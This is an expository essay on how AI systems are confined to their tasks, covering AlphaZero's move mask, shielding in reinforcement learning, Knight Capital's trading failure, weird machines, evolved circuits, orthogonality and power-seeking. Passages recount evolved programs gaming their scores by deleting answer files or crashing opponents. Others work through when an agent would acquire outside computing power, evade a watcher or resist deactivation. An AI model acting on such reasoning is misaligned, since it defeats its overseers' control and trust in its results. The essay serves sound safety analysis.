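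Finally, the program returns the move with the most visits. Chess websites may also label a move, for example as a blunder, but the websites add those labels themselves. According to the Stockfish FAQ, that engine supplies only evaluations and the move it rates best.

The objective matters only during training. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the rules score each finished game as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

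(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result, v. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match π, the shares of visits that the search gave to each move. The third, scaled by the constant c, keeps the weights small. An objective's goal scope is the part of the world whose states it ranks as better or worse. Here, that part is the result of a chess game. To make the program favour moves that earned money or kept subscribers happy, someone would have to define z differently.

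The same AlphaZero algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. They gave each copy its own rules, input grids and list of moves, so it could play only that game. The list had 11,259 entries for shogi and 362 for Go.

### The same program with random weights

AlphaZero would play only legal moves even if all its learned weights were replaced with random numbers. The network would give an arbitrary estimate of the result and 4,672 arbitrary move scores, but the mask would still set every illegal move to zero, so the search tree would contain only legal moves and the program would return one of them. It would play terribly, although it might well find a checkmate in one move, because the search scores finished games by the rules, without using the network.

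Anyone could try this with Leela Chess Zero, because the program reads its weights from a separate file, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Silver and colleagues in effect ran the same test, because AlphaZero's training began with random weights.

The argument holds for any weights that are ordinary numbers the computer can handle. It therefore applies to every network that training could produce, including one that plays better than any person and one that nobody understands.

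Without the mask, whether a move is legal depends on the network's training. lczerolens' *Move Prediction*, from the guide to a library for studying these networks, takes the highest-scoring move without a mask, relying on most networks having trained only on legal moves. This will usually work with a trained network. With random weights, if every entry on Leela's list were equally likely to score highest, the first move of the game would be legal only about 1% of the time.

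### An engine whose analysis depends on memory

The amount of memory a user gives an engine can change its play. Engines keep a table of positions they have already evaluated, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Each position has a 64-bit key, and some of those bits determine its place in the table. Two positions can be assigned the same place, and the engine may then overwrite one evaluation or use the wrong one. The memory setting changes the size of the table, and therefore which positions share a place.

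The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2007), in *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs*, showed that the chess engine Toga II analysed a drawn endgame differently with 64 megabytes of memory for its table than with 32. Regan then changed the point from which the engine counted moves towards a draw under the fifty-move rule. This barely changed the evaluation but was enough to reverse the effect. Regan called it a "Digital Butterfly Effect".

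Collisions, which Regan blamed, may not be the whole explanation. In a forum thread, *Best move changes with hash table size*, the programmer H. G. Muller pointed out that using a table can alter the search unless the engine accepts only results from exactly the depth it needs. A larger table keeps more results from other depths, so its size could affect the search even if no two positions collided.

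Some of the errors were large. In 2005 a collision made the engine Shredder blunder a bishop and lose a tournament game. In *Chess Engine Anomalies* (2007), Regan shows Deep Fritz putting White more than seven pawns ahead in a drawn position when it ran on three processor cores, but only about 2.5 ahead on one. He generally could not reproduce its multi-core results exactly.

All this happened on the board, because a wrong evaluation can only change which legal move looks best. Regan's page *Computer Chess* explains that programmers do without safety measures for the table because a bad entry "causes no more disaster than losing one game". They would need to be more careful if an engine also played moves from the table without checking that they were legal, since the legality check has to come after any part that might go wrong.

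### Which limit holds if the others fail

AlphaZero's outputs reach the world through its action interface, which accepts only one legal move per turn. Its objective limits what training rewards, and its representation, meaning what its inputs and internal model can describe, limits what it can take into account. These limits can fail separately, although people often treat them as one property called narrowness.

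Suppose someone gives a chess program a camera that shows the opponent's face, and it learns in training that certain moves unsettle nervous players. The program now represents something outside the board, but it can still only respond with a legal move. If the owner also changed its objective to the money they win by betting on the game, the program might start losing on purpose when the odds were good, but its outputs would still be legal moves.

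Suppose the representation and the objective stay the same, but the list of actions gains one that deletes a file from the computer. Nothing in the program represents files, and deleting one doesn't help it win. But with random weights, the deletion is one of 21 options on the first move. Trained weights might make it rare, but AlphaZero's training adds noise to the probabilities so that the search tries moves that look unpromising. The program would probably delete a file sooner or later. A language model that plays chess through a computer's command line has a great many actions of this kind available.

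If the objective and the representation both fail, the list of outputs still rules out forbidden outputs, but they can't rule those outputs out if the list fails. The list is much weaker against outside effects, because these come from outputs it permits. Forty moves can carry nearly 200 bits, so a game could spell out a message of about 25 characters to someone who knows the code. AlphaZero is unlikely to send one, because its training rewards only results and its inputs don't describe a reader. The objective and the representation also make it unlikely to use its moves for other purposes outside the game, but they don't stop those moves from having outside effects by accident.

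### Shields for systems without a rulebook

Chess is unusually easy to filter because a move's legality doesn't depend on what happens later. A car driving towards a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so a filter that blocked only the final metre of driving would act too late.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a filter that plans ahead, called a shield. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The shield is separate from the learner. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions, much like the mask in AlphaZero, or checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

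One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the full rate add 6 litres if nobody is using any water. That would bring 93 litres to 99, which is safe, but 94 litres to 100, which is not. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again.

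Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits automatically by treating the problem as a game against the environment. They write down what must never happen and a simplified model of what the environment can do. An algorithm then finds W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid every forbidden state for ever, however the environment behaves within the model. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the system in W.

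If the system starts in W, the proof works as it did for the logistic map at r = 4. W is an invariant set, because every state in it has at least one permitted action and none of these actions leads out. The proof assumes nothing about how the learner chooses among them, so the random-weights test works here too. The tank won't overflow even if the learner chooses at random or was trained to cause an overflow.

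Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive round a block. Without the shield, the car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, but with it the car never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield made the learner surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering its score. Computing the shield took two seconds for the car and less than one second for the tank.

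The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If a burst pipe let in 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even if the shield worked perfectly. Formally, the controller would still have succeeded, because the proof covers only environments that behave as the model allows. The shield must also be able to observe whatever safety depends on, and every action must pass through it.

The shield's caution also has drawbacks. It would keep the valve closed at 95 litres even if somebody was about to run a bath, because the model includes the possibility that nobody uses any water. More complicated problems also need larger shields, since the number of states to consider is the number in the model multiplied by the number in the safety rule. And the learner may never learn to act safely by itself. If the shield always replaces unsafe actions and the learner still gets the usual reward,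 the learner can keep proposing them, so removing the shield after training could be disastrous.

Much of the recent work tries to do without an exact model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still computes its shield once, before training, and gives it to the learner as a mask of permitted actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that people seldom know the relevant dynamics in practice. Their method estimates a range of probabilities from samples and builds a shield that works for the whole range, with a guarantee that holds with high confidence rather than certainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also learns how its system behaves, and proves a lower limit on the probability that the system always obeys its constraints.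 *RECREG* (2026) has a mode that uses no model and instead learns to estimate how safe each action is.

These methods can handle problems that the original one can't, but they give up some of its advantages. The 2017 proof holds however badly the learning goes. If the shield is itself learned, its guarantee depends on having enough data and on that data resembling what the system encounters later.

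### Four million permitted trades

On 1 August 2012, a simple trading program lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through an interface that did little except buy and sell shares. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

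The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges and other trading venues. An old function in it, called Power Peg, was supposed to stop sending the smaller orders once they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

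In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an older function, Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in some companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others.

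In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Because of its trades, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

The exchanges accepted these orders as ordinary orders to buy or sell shares. Some were unlawful, because Knight had marked many sales as sales of shares it owned when it didn't own them. But a filter that checked only whether each message was a valid order would have passed them. The interface kept the program to trading, just as AlphaZero's interface keeps it to chess. But it didn't limit how many orders the program could send, and each order could move real money and change share prices.

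None of this took intelligence. The program had no model of the market, pursued no objective with its trades, and learned nothing. Anyone who had read the code and known which server lacked the update could have predicted what it would do. The disaster began with a fault, but the program did the damage through outputs it was permitted to produce, and those outputs would have done the same damage if a highly intelligent program had chosen them.

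Human supervision was too slow and at one point made things worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those too.

A limit on the whole sequence of orders would have worked better. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control could have blocked any order that took the total above what the customer had asked for, without predicting the market or finding the fault. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC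 called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control these risks.

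## How implementations depart from their specifications

AlphaZero plays only legal moves whatever its weights are, provided that its programmers wrote the legal-move mask correctly and the computer runs it as written. Either condition can fail. At Knight Capital, old code on one server made the trading program do something its owners never intended. A fault like this can make the actual program's behaviour set larger than the specified program's. Whether that threatens confinement depends on what the extra behaviours are and how likely they are to occur.

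### The machine the programmer meant

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien starts with the machine a programmer wants, which has a set of states and a rule for which state follows each input. That machine isn't available to buy, so the programmer writes software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. Dullien calls the imitated machine the intended finite-state machine. It has no bugs by definition, and he points out that nobody can define a software flaw without some idea of what the flawless version would have done.

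The computer has far more states than the machine it imitates. For example, a program might control a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. The program stores the colour in one byte, as 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for amber. A byte can hold 256 values, so the other 253 stand for no colour. Every ten seconds the program adds 1 to the byte and, if the result is 3, sets it to 0. Then it lights the red lamp for 0, the green lamp for 1 and the amber lamp for anything else.

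In normal operation, the byte briefly holds 3 between the addition and the reset. Dullien calls this a transitory state because it always leads to an intended state before the program outputs anything. He calls any state that is neither intended nor transitory a weird state.

Suppose an electrical disturbance flips one bit while the light is green and turns the 1 into a 5. The program has no check for this, so it applies its usual rule and gets 6, then 7, then 8. Because the result is not 3, the reset doesn't happen, and the light stays amber for nearly 42 minutes, until the byte passes 255 and wraps round to 0.

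The flipped bit was the only malfunction. After that, the computer carried out every instruction correctly, but on values the instructions were not written for. Dullien (2016) explains in a talk on the same ideas, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, that a program usually can't detect that it has entered a weird state. It keeps running until some operation fails, and each step usually turns one weird state into another. He calls the result a weird machine. Nobody designed it, and whoever supplies the program's input is in effect programming it.

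Dullien thinks programmers' mistakes are probably the most common source of weird states. Hardware faults and errors in storing or copying the program can also cause them.

How the light behaves after the fault depends on details that the specification leaves out. If the traffic light's program resets the byte whenever the result is 3 *or more*, the same flipped bit makes the light skip amber once and then work normally. Without a fault, the two versions light the lamps identically. Both versions light exactly one of the three lamps whatever the byte holds, so the fault can produce a forbidden sequence of colours but not a fourth colour.

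Dullien proved a similar difference between two versions of a small server. The server stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret that it should reveal only to someone who supplies that password. One version keeps the entries in a plain list, and the other keeps them in a chain where each entry holds the memory address of the next. Dullien considered an attacker who can flip any one bit of memory at any moment, except in a few protected cells.

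With the plain list, the flip gives no real advantage, because someone who could not flip bits could do as well with at most 10,000 extra requests, very few compared with the roughly four billion possible passwords. One flipped bit in the chain, however, can be enough to make the server reveal the secret. Dullien suspects that the addresses cause this, because it is hard to keep control of a program in which one memory cell refers to another.

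### Testing programs with random input

Fuzz testing looks for such faults by feeding programs random input. The method began when a computer scientist was working from home over a phone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed several standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up with a systematic test in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They compared the test to a random walk through a machine's states in search of undefined ones.

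"An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities" reports tests of 88 utilities, the standard programs that come with an operating system, such as text editors and compilers. Each received random strings of up to 100,000 characters, some with control characters that no one would normally type. A program counted as failing only if it crashed or seemed to loop for ever. The tests covered seven versions of Unix, although one of them was tested with only one program. On each of the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed.

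Three decades later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the experiment on current systems with inputs of up to 100 million characters (*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, 2021). Nine of 74 utilities failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). These rates are lower than the original ones but higher than the 9% the team found for Linux in 1995 and the 7% for macOS in 2006. The larger inputs may explain some of the rise, because nine utilities failed only on inputs bigger than any in the earlier studies.

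AI-written programs have the same kinds of faults, though apparently fewer. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals, under human supervision. Fuzz testing exposed 19 distinct failures in the standard versions and five in the new ones. For example, the standard version of *less*, a program for reading text files, sometimes crashed because it read one place past the end of a table of screen rows, a table that the AI-written version does not have.

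An implementation can also do less than its specification requires. The AI-written version of *make*, a tool for building software, passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of AI review, but at first it could build little more than a simple program. A missing feature of this kind does not threaten confinement, because it removes behaviours instead of adding them.

Failure rates are only a rough guide to weird states. Some of the programs that hung were working correctly but very slowly, such as a calculator computing a number with hundreds of thousands of digits. A program that entered a weird state, printed a wrong answer and stopped normally would have passed, because none of these fuzz tests checked whether the output was correct.

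The rates also don't measure how much a program can do when it works properly. One of the ten utilities was *dash*, a shell, which runs the commands a user types. Shafique and colleagues warn that random characters could make a shell start other programs or even reboot the computer, so they ran it in an isolated container. A shell that reboots the computer when its input contains that command is following its specification. A shell with no bugs can therefore affect far more of the computer than a chess program full of bugs is likely to.

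### Why most faults end in a crash

A weird state usually ends in a crash, as one did in pdfTeX, a typesetting program. A variable determines where the program's messages go. The value 17 means the screen, 16 means nowhere, and 0 to 15 mean numbered files. To turn messages off, the program subtracts 1 from the variable instead of setting it to 16. Miller and colleagues found a random input that made it subtract 1 twice. The program then tried to write to file 15, which was not open, and crashed.

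A program in a weird state soon attempts something impossible, because values that make sense in one place seldom make sense in another. Often it treats a meaningless number as a memory address and the computer stops it, though some computers do so later than others. In their 1989 study, Miller and colleagues describe a fault that made one program read from address zero. A Sun computer stopped the program at once. A VAX allowed the read, which returned some machine instructions, and the program crashed when it used part of those as another address.

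For a fault to make a chess program send an email, the program would have to open a network connection, contact a mail server and send a valid address and message in the correct format. The chance of a fault producing this whole series of steps by accident is negligible.

A fault can therefore lead to useful behaviour outside the specification only if the hardware and operating system allow a series of steps from one to the other. Some programs have no such series. For example, a chess computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever its memory contains. Where a series does exist, something has to select it from the enormous number that end in a crash, as Ashby argued about answers in general.

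Dullien writes that experts have repeatedly judged faults to be harmless, only for somebody to find a way to use them. The low odds of a fault causing harm by accident are therefore no protection against someone who is looking for a way to use it. An automatic search can also find such a way, even if nobody wanted it to.

### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a design by producing many variants, scoring each one, making altered copies of the best and repeating. Engineers usually score the variants in a simulation, but in the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, scored them on a real chip. He described the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

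The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells and selected for circuits that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. After thousands of generations, the search produced a circuit that worked without the clock or other timing components an engineer would normally use. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that some parts that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential.

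Engineers treat each cell of the chip as a logic gate whose output is either on or off, but the transistors inside are analogue devices whose voltages pass through every value in between. Bird and Layzell say in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the evolved circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance, which is the slight ability of any wiring to store charge. The engineers' description of the chip left this property out. The circuit still used it to do the job that Thompson had selected for, so its outputs stayed within the task domain.

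Paul Layzell's search also used unexpected means, but some of the resulting circuits didn't work as intended. Layzell wanted an oscillator without capacitors that would produce a steady alternating signal at 25,000 cycles per second. He built a board with ten transistors that a computer could connect in different ways through electronic switches. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to get the search started.

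Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby desktop computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

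Layzell had described transistors and switches, but the search was testing them together with the board, the measuring equipment and the room. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Other circuits, from earlier experiments, worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was connected.

The evolved radio supports the remark that every computer is part of the physical world, but exploiting that fact required a search that tested each circuit on the real board, where a stray signal raised the score. Layzell had also dropped the usual design rules that keep circuits predictable. The radio waves gave the circuit an unplanned input, but its output was still a voltage on the wire to the measuring equipment, and it had not evolved to send radio signals.

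### A legal move that crashed the opponent

An implementation can also cover less than its specification describes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. One comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board.

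Most of the students' programs searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm that selected for winning. The network could output very large coordinates, and it evolved to win many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

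The network's distant move was legal because the rules described an infinite board, but the opponents' computers had finite memory and crashed. A permitted output therefore had an effect outside the game. The search selected for these crashes because the opponent then forfeited, which counted as a win. Limiting the board to a size that every program could store would have prevented this, as the nine squares of ordinary tic-tac-toe do.

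In another of the accounts, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to try to repair faulty programs. It scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. The candidates were supposed to produce the right text, but the computer also let them delete files, so they could do more than the researchers had in mind.

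Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so the stories show that searches can find these paths, but not how often they do. In the program-repair cases, the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

A simulation would have prevented the evolved radio. Bird and Layzell argue that whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance what can affect what, so a simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves that the simulation leaves out. But the simulation's actual code limits the search, and that code may differ from the physics the programmer meant to write. Lehman and colleagues describe software evolved to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The simulator could not store very large forces and recorded some of them as zero. The search quickly found controllers that produced enormous forces,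 and the simulator scored their landings as perfectly gentle.

AlphaZero's training also depends on a coded version of the rules of chess. If that code had let rooks move diagonally in some rare position, training would probably have taught AlphaZero to exploit the mistake, because doing so would have helped it win games. If the code is correct, no physical side effect of the computation improves the score, so training does not select for such effects.

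### What a proof of confinement covers

A proof that a program is confined shows that B lies inside D, provided the machine behaves according to the model. The model may be the program's source code, in which case the proof depends on the compiler translating that code correctly. A more detailed proof can include the translated code and the processor's design. Every such proof eventually depends on an assumption about physical components, which engineers can support only with tests.

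In his talk, Dullien makes the same point about the phrase "provably correct", which he takes to mean that no path through the software alone leads to a weird state. A flipped bit is not such a path, so a proof covers it only if the model includes it. His proof for the password server covers one flipped bit outside the protected cells, but not two. The safer version is also slower, because it may have to search all 5,000 entries to find a password.

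How well a model fits hardware depends partly on how people use the hardware. The description of Thompson's chip as a grid of logic gates works for ordinary designs because engineers follow rules that make it work, such as giving signals time to settle before anything reads them. The description failed when a search was free to ignore those rules. When the Sussex researchers simulated Layzell's successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. Even a valid proof based on that simulation would not have been a reliable guide to the real circuits. A proof about a conventional program on a standard processor is much more likely to hold for the real machine.

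A bit flip after AlphaZero's legality check could turn a legal move into an illegal one. A second computer could check each move before it reaches the board. If each computer let an illegal move through once in a billion moves, and their faults were independent, both would fail on the same move about once in 10¹⁸ moves. Bit flips in separate machines are nearly independent, but if both computers run the same rules code, they share any mistake in it, and the second check gives no protection against that mistake.

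## Whether intelligence widens a system's goals or its means

A chess engine with a correct legality check can only play chess, however strong it becomes. A system that can run commands or write to people could do many things outside its job, and which of them it does depends on its goals and the means it can find. There is little support for the idea, held by some people, that a system's goals grow with its intelligence. There is much better support for the idea that, under conditions simple enough to write down, intelligence widens the range of means a system can find.

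### Which combinations are possible

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent agent could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself may not stay intelligent for long.

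In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version in three steps. Superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, as mathematical ideals and as physical machines. If people can build AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. The same is true of any superintelligence that people could build, directly or indirectly.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not predict which ones training will produce. Bostrom notes that it doesn't even imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for treating hostile goals as likely just because they are possible. The criticism is fair, because training can make some of the possible goals much more likely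 than others.

According to the thesis, a chess program could become more intelligent without starting to care about anything beyond chess, including people. Armstrong concludes that high intelligence is no reason to presume that an agent is moral, so people have to find out its goals directly.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals in arguing against fear of AI. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, but that intelligence itself does not require those goals.

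Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use novel means to attain a goal. Under this definition, an agent with no wish to dominate anyone might still find that taking over other people's computers is a novel means to its goal. Pinker calls stories of this kind self-refuting, because they need an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand what people asked for. By his own distinction between intelligence and goals, though, a system can understand a request without wanting what the person meant. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory could forecast its owner's bankruptcy perfectly and keep making bottles, because its objective gives bankruptcy no weight.

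Pinker's better reply is that without human cooperation such an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". This is a claim about the action interface, and it is true of a system with few outputs but much less true of one that people have already connected to their email and servers.

### Stepping out of the game

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control assumes general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater. The orthogonality thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so orthogonality may not hold for it. Chess and Go programs already have superhuman instrumental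 intelligence, but they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the 64 squares, so Müller and Cannon ask how it could ever leave that "frame".

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, the program works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Yet it never concludes that winning by superior play is more honourable, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the program can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

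There is a reason, however, to distinguish reasoning about means from reasoning about goals. A system that picks whatever makes winning most likely will act on the prediction "A bribe would make me more likely to win." The thought "Some things are more important than winning" changes its choice only if one of its own goals gives those other things weight. The system could correctly predict that a bribe would disgust everyone and still rank it first. Müller and Cannon consider the related view that no goal is better than any other, and reply that its defenders need to argue for it, since people do revise their goals on reflection. It is reasonable to demand an argument from anyone who claims that a general intelligence would keep its goals, but the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that one could.

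Their point about chess still holds despite this reply, since getting better at chess does not give a system the ability to look beyond the board. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### A narrow goal with wide means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue these things without feeling any urge towards them,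 just as people with very different aims file tax returns though hardly any of them have a drive to do it.

Müller and Cannon retell an example of Omohundro's in which a computer's goal is to maximise its chess performance. It works out that more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival would all help. Its means of pursuing the goal therefore extend far beyond chess, although the goal itself has not changed.

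Some arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose that an agent values only winning its current game of chess and expects to win with probability 0.90. More computing power would raise this to 0.95. Getting it has a cost, c, in lost chances of winning, perhaps because the agent's clock runs while it looks for a server. The agent prefers to get the computing power if

0.95 − c > 0.90,

which means that c must be below 0.05. It will leave the board only if three conditions all hold:

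- Its action set contains an output, or a sequence of outputs, that obtains computing power.
- It represents the option, so that its model of the world connects those outputs with a better chance of winning.
- It estimates the cost at less than 0.05.

If any one of these conditions is not met, an agent that always takes the option it rates best stays at the board. AlphaZero does not meet the first two. A language model that plays chess through a command line and has read about renting servers may meet both, in which case only the cost could keep it at the board.

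The attempt may carry a risk of punishment. If the owner catches the agent with probability q and declares the game lost, the agent's chance of winning is 0.95(1 − q), which is above 0.90 only if q is below about 5.3%. If the owner catches one attempt in ten, the agent does better not to try. But the agent acts on its own estimate of q, so it will still try if it wrongly believes nobody is watching.

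Of the three conditions, intelligence helps most with the second, because an agent with a better model of the world recognises more of its options. It may also reduce the disadvantages of leaving the domain, since a better planner wastes less time and is harder to catch. Intelligence doesn't add outputs to the interface, but a more intelligent agent may find new uses for the existing ones. For example, if the agent can output text that people read, it could ask someone to rent a server.

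Greater skill at the task itself, by contrast, gives an agent less reason to leave its task domain. An agent that already wins 99% of its games can raise its chance of winning by at most 0.01 by acting outside the game, so an expected loss of 0.02 from doing so is enough to keep it within the game.

How far into the future the goal extends also matters. If the agent values its next 1,000 games equally, the same computing power would bring 50 extra wins, and the agent would sacrifice 49 games to get it. If the agent gives up nothing to get resources, even a small, finite goal can justify getting more. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

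Bostrom also points out that acquiring things often isn't worth the effort or resources it takes, especially for agents that lack easy ways to do it. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests the part of its brain it no longer needs.

### What most goals would favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of finite lists of states and actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

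They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

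A small case shows how the theorem works. An agent can go left, where it shuts down permanently, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. The rewards for these three final states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent's only goal is to maximise its long-run average reward. The highest reward goes to shutdown in two of the six possible orders and to one of the rooms in the other four, so going right is optimal in those four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, going right would be optimal in 99% of the possible orders.

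More generally, suppose the long-run options in one direction include a copy of those in another, and the two sets don't overlap. Then, for any reward function, going where there are more options does at least as well under at least half of the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this lower bound from half to three-quarters for an example in the earlier paper. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

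The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, its policy is optimal, and the environment has the necessary symmetry. "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

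Even an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one road gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the agent needs that road only when the third state is the best, which happens a third of the time.

We can infer little about a particular goal from what is true of most goals. A chess engine, for example, aims for checkmate, which ends the game and leaves no moves, even though an average over possible goals would suggest keeping the game going.

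The theorem also starts from a list of states and actions. If the list contains only chess positions and legal moves, power only means having more options on the board. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". That qualification is the first condition in the computing-power example.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to a step in Bostrom's reasoning, arguing that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow will not try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to the shop to improve its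 own intelligence.

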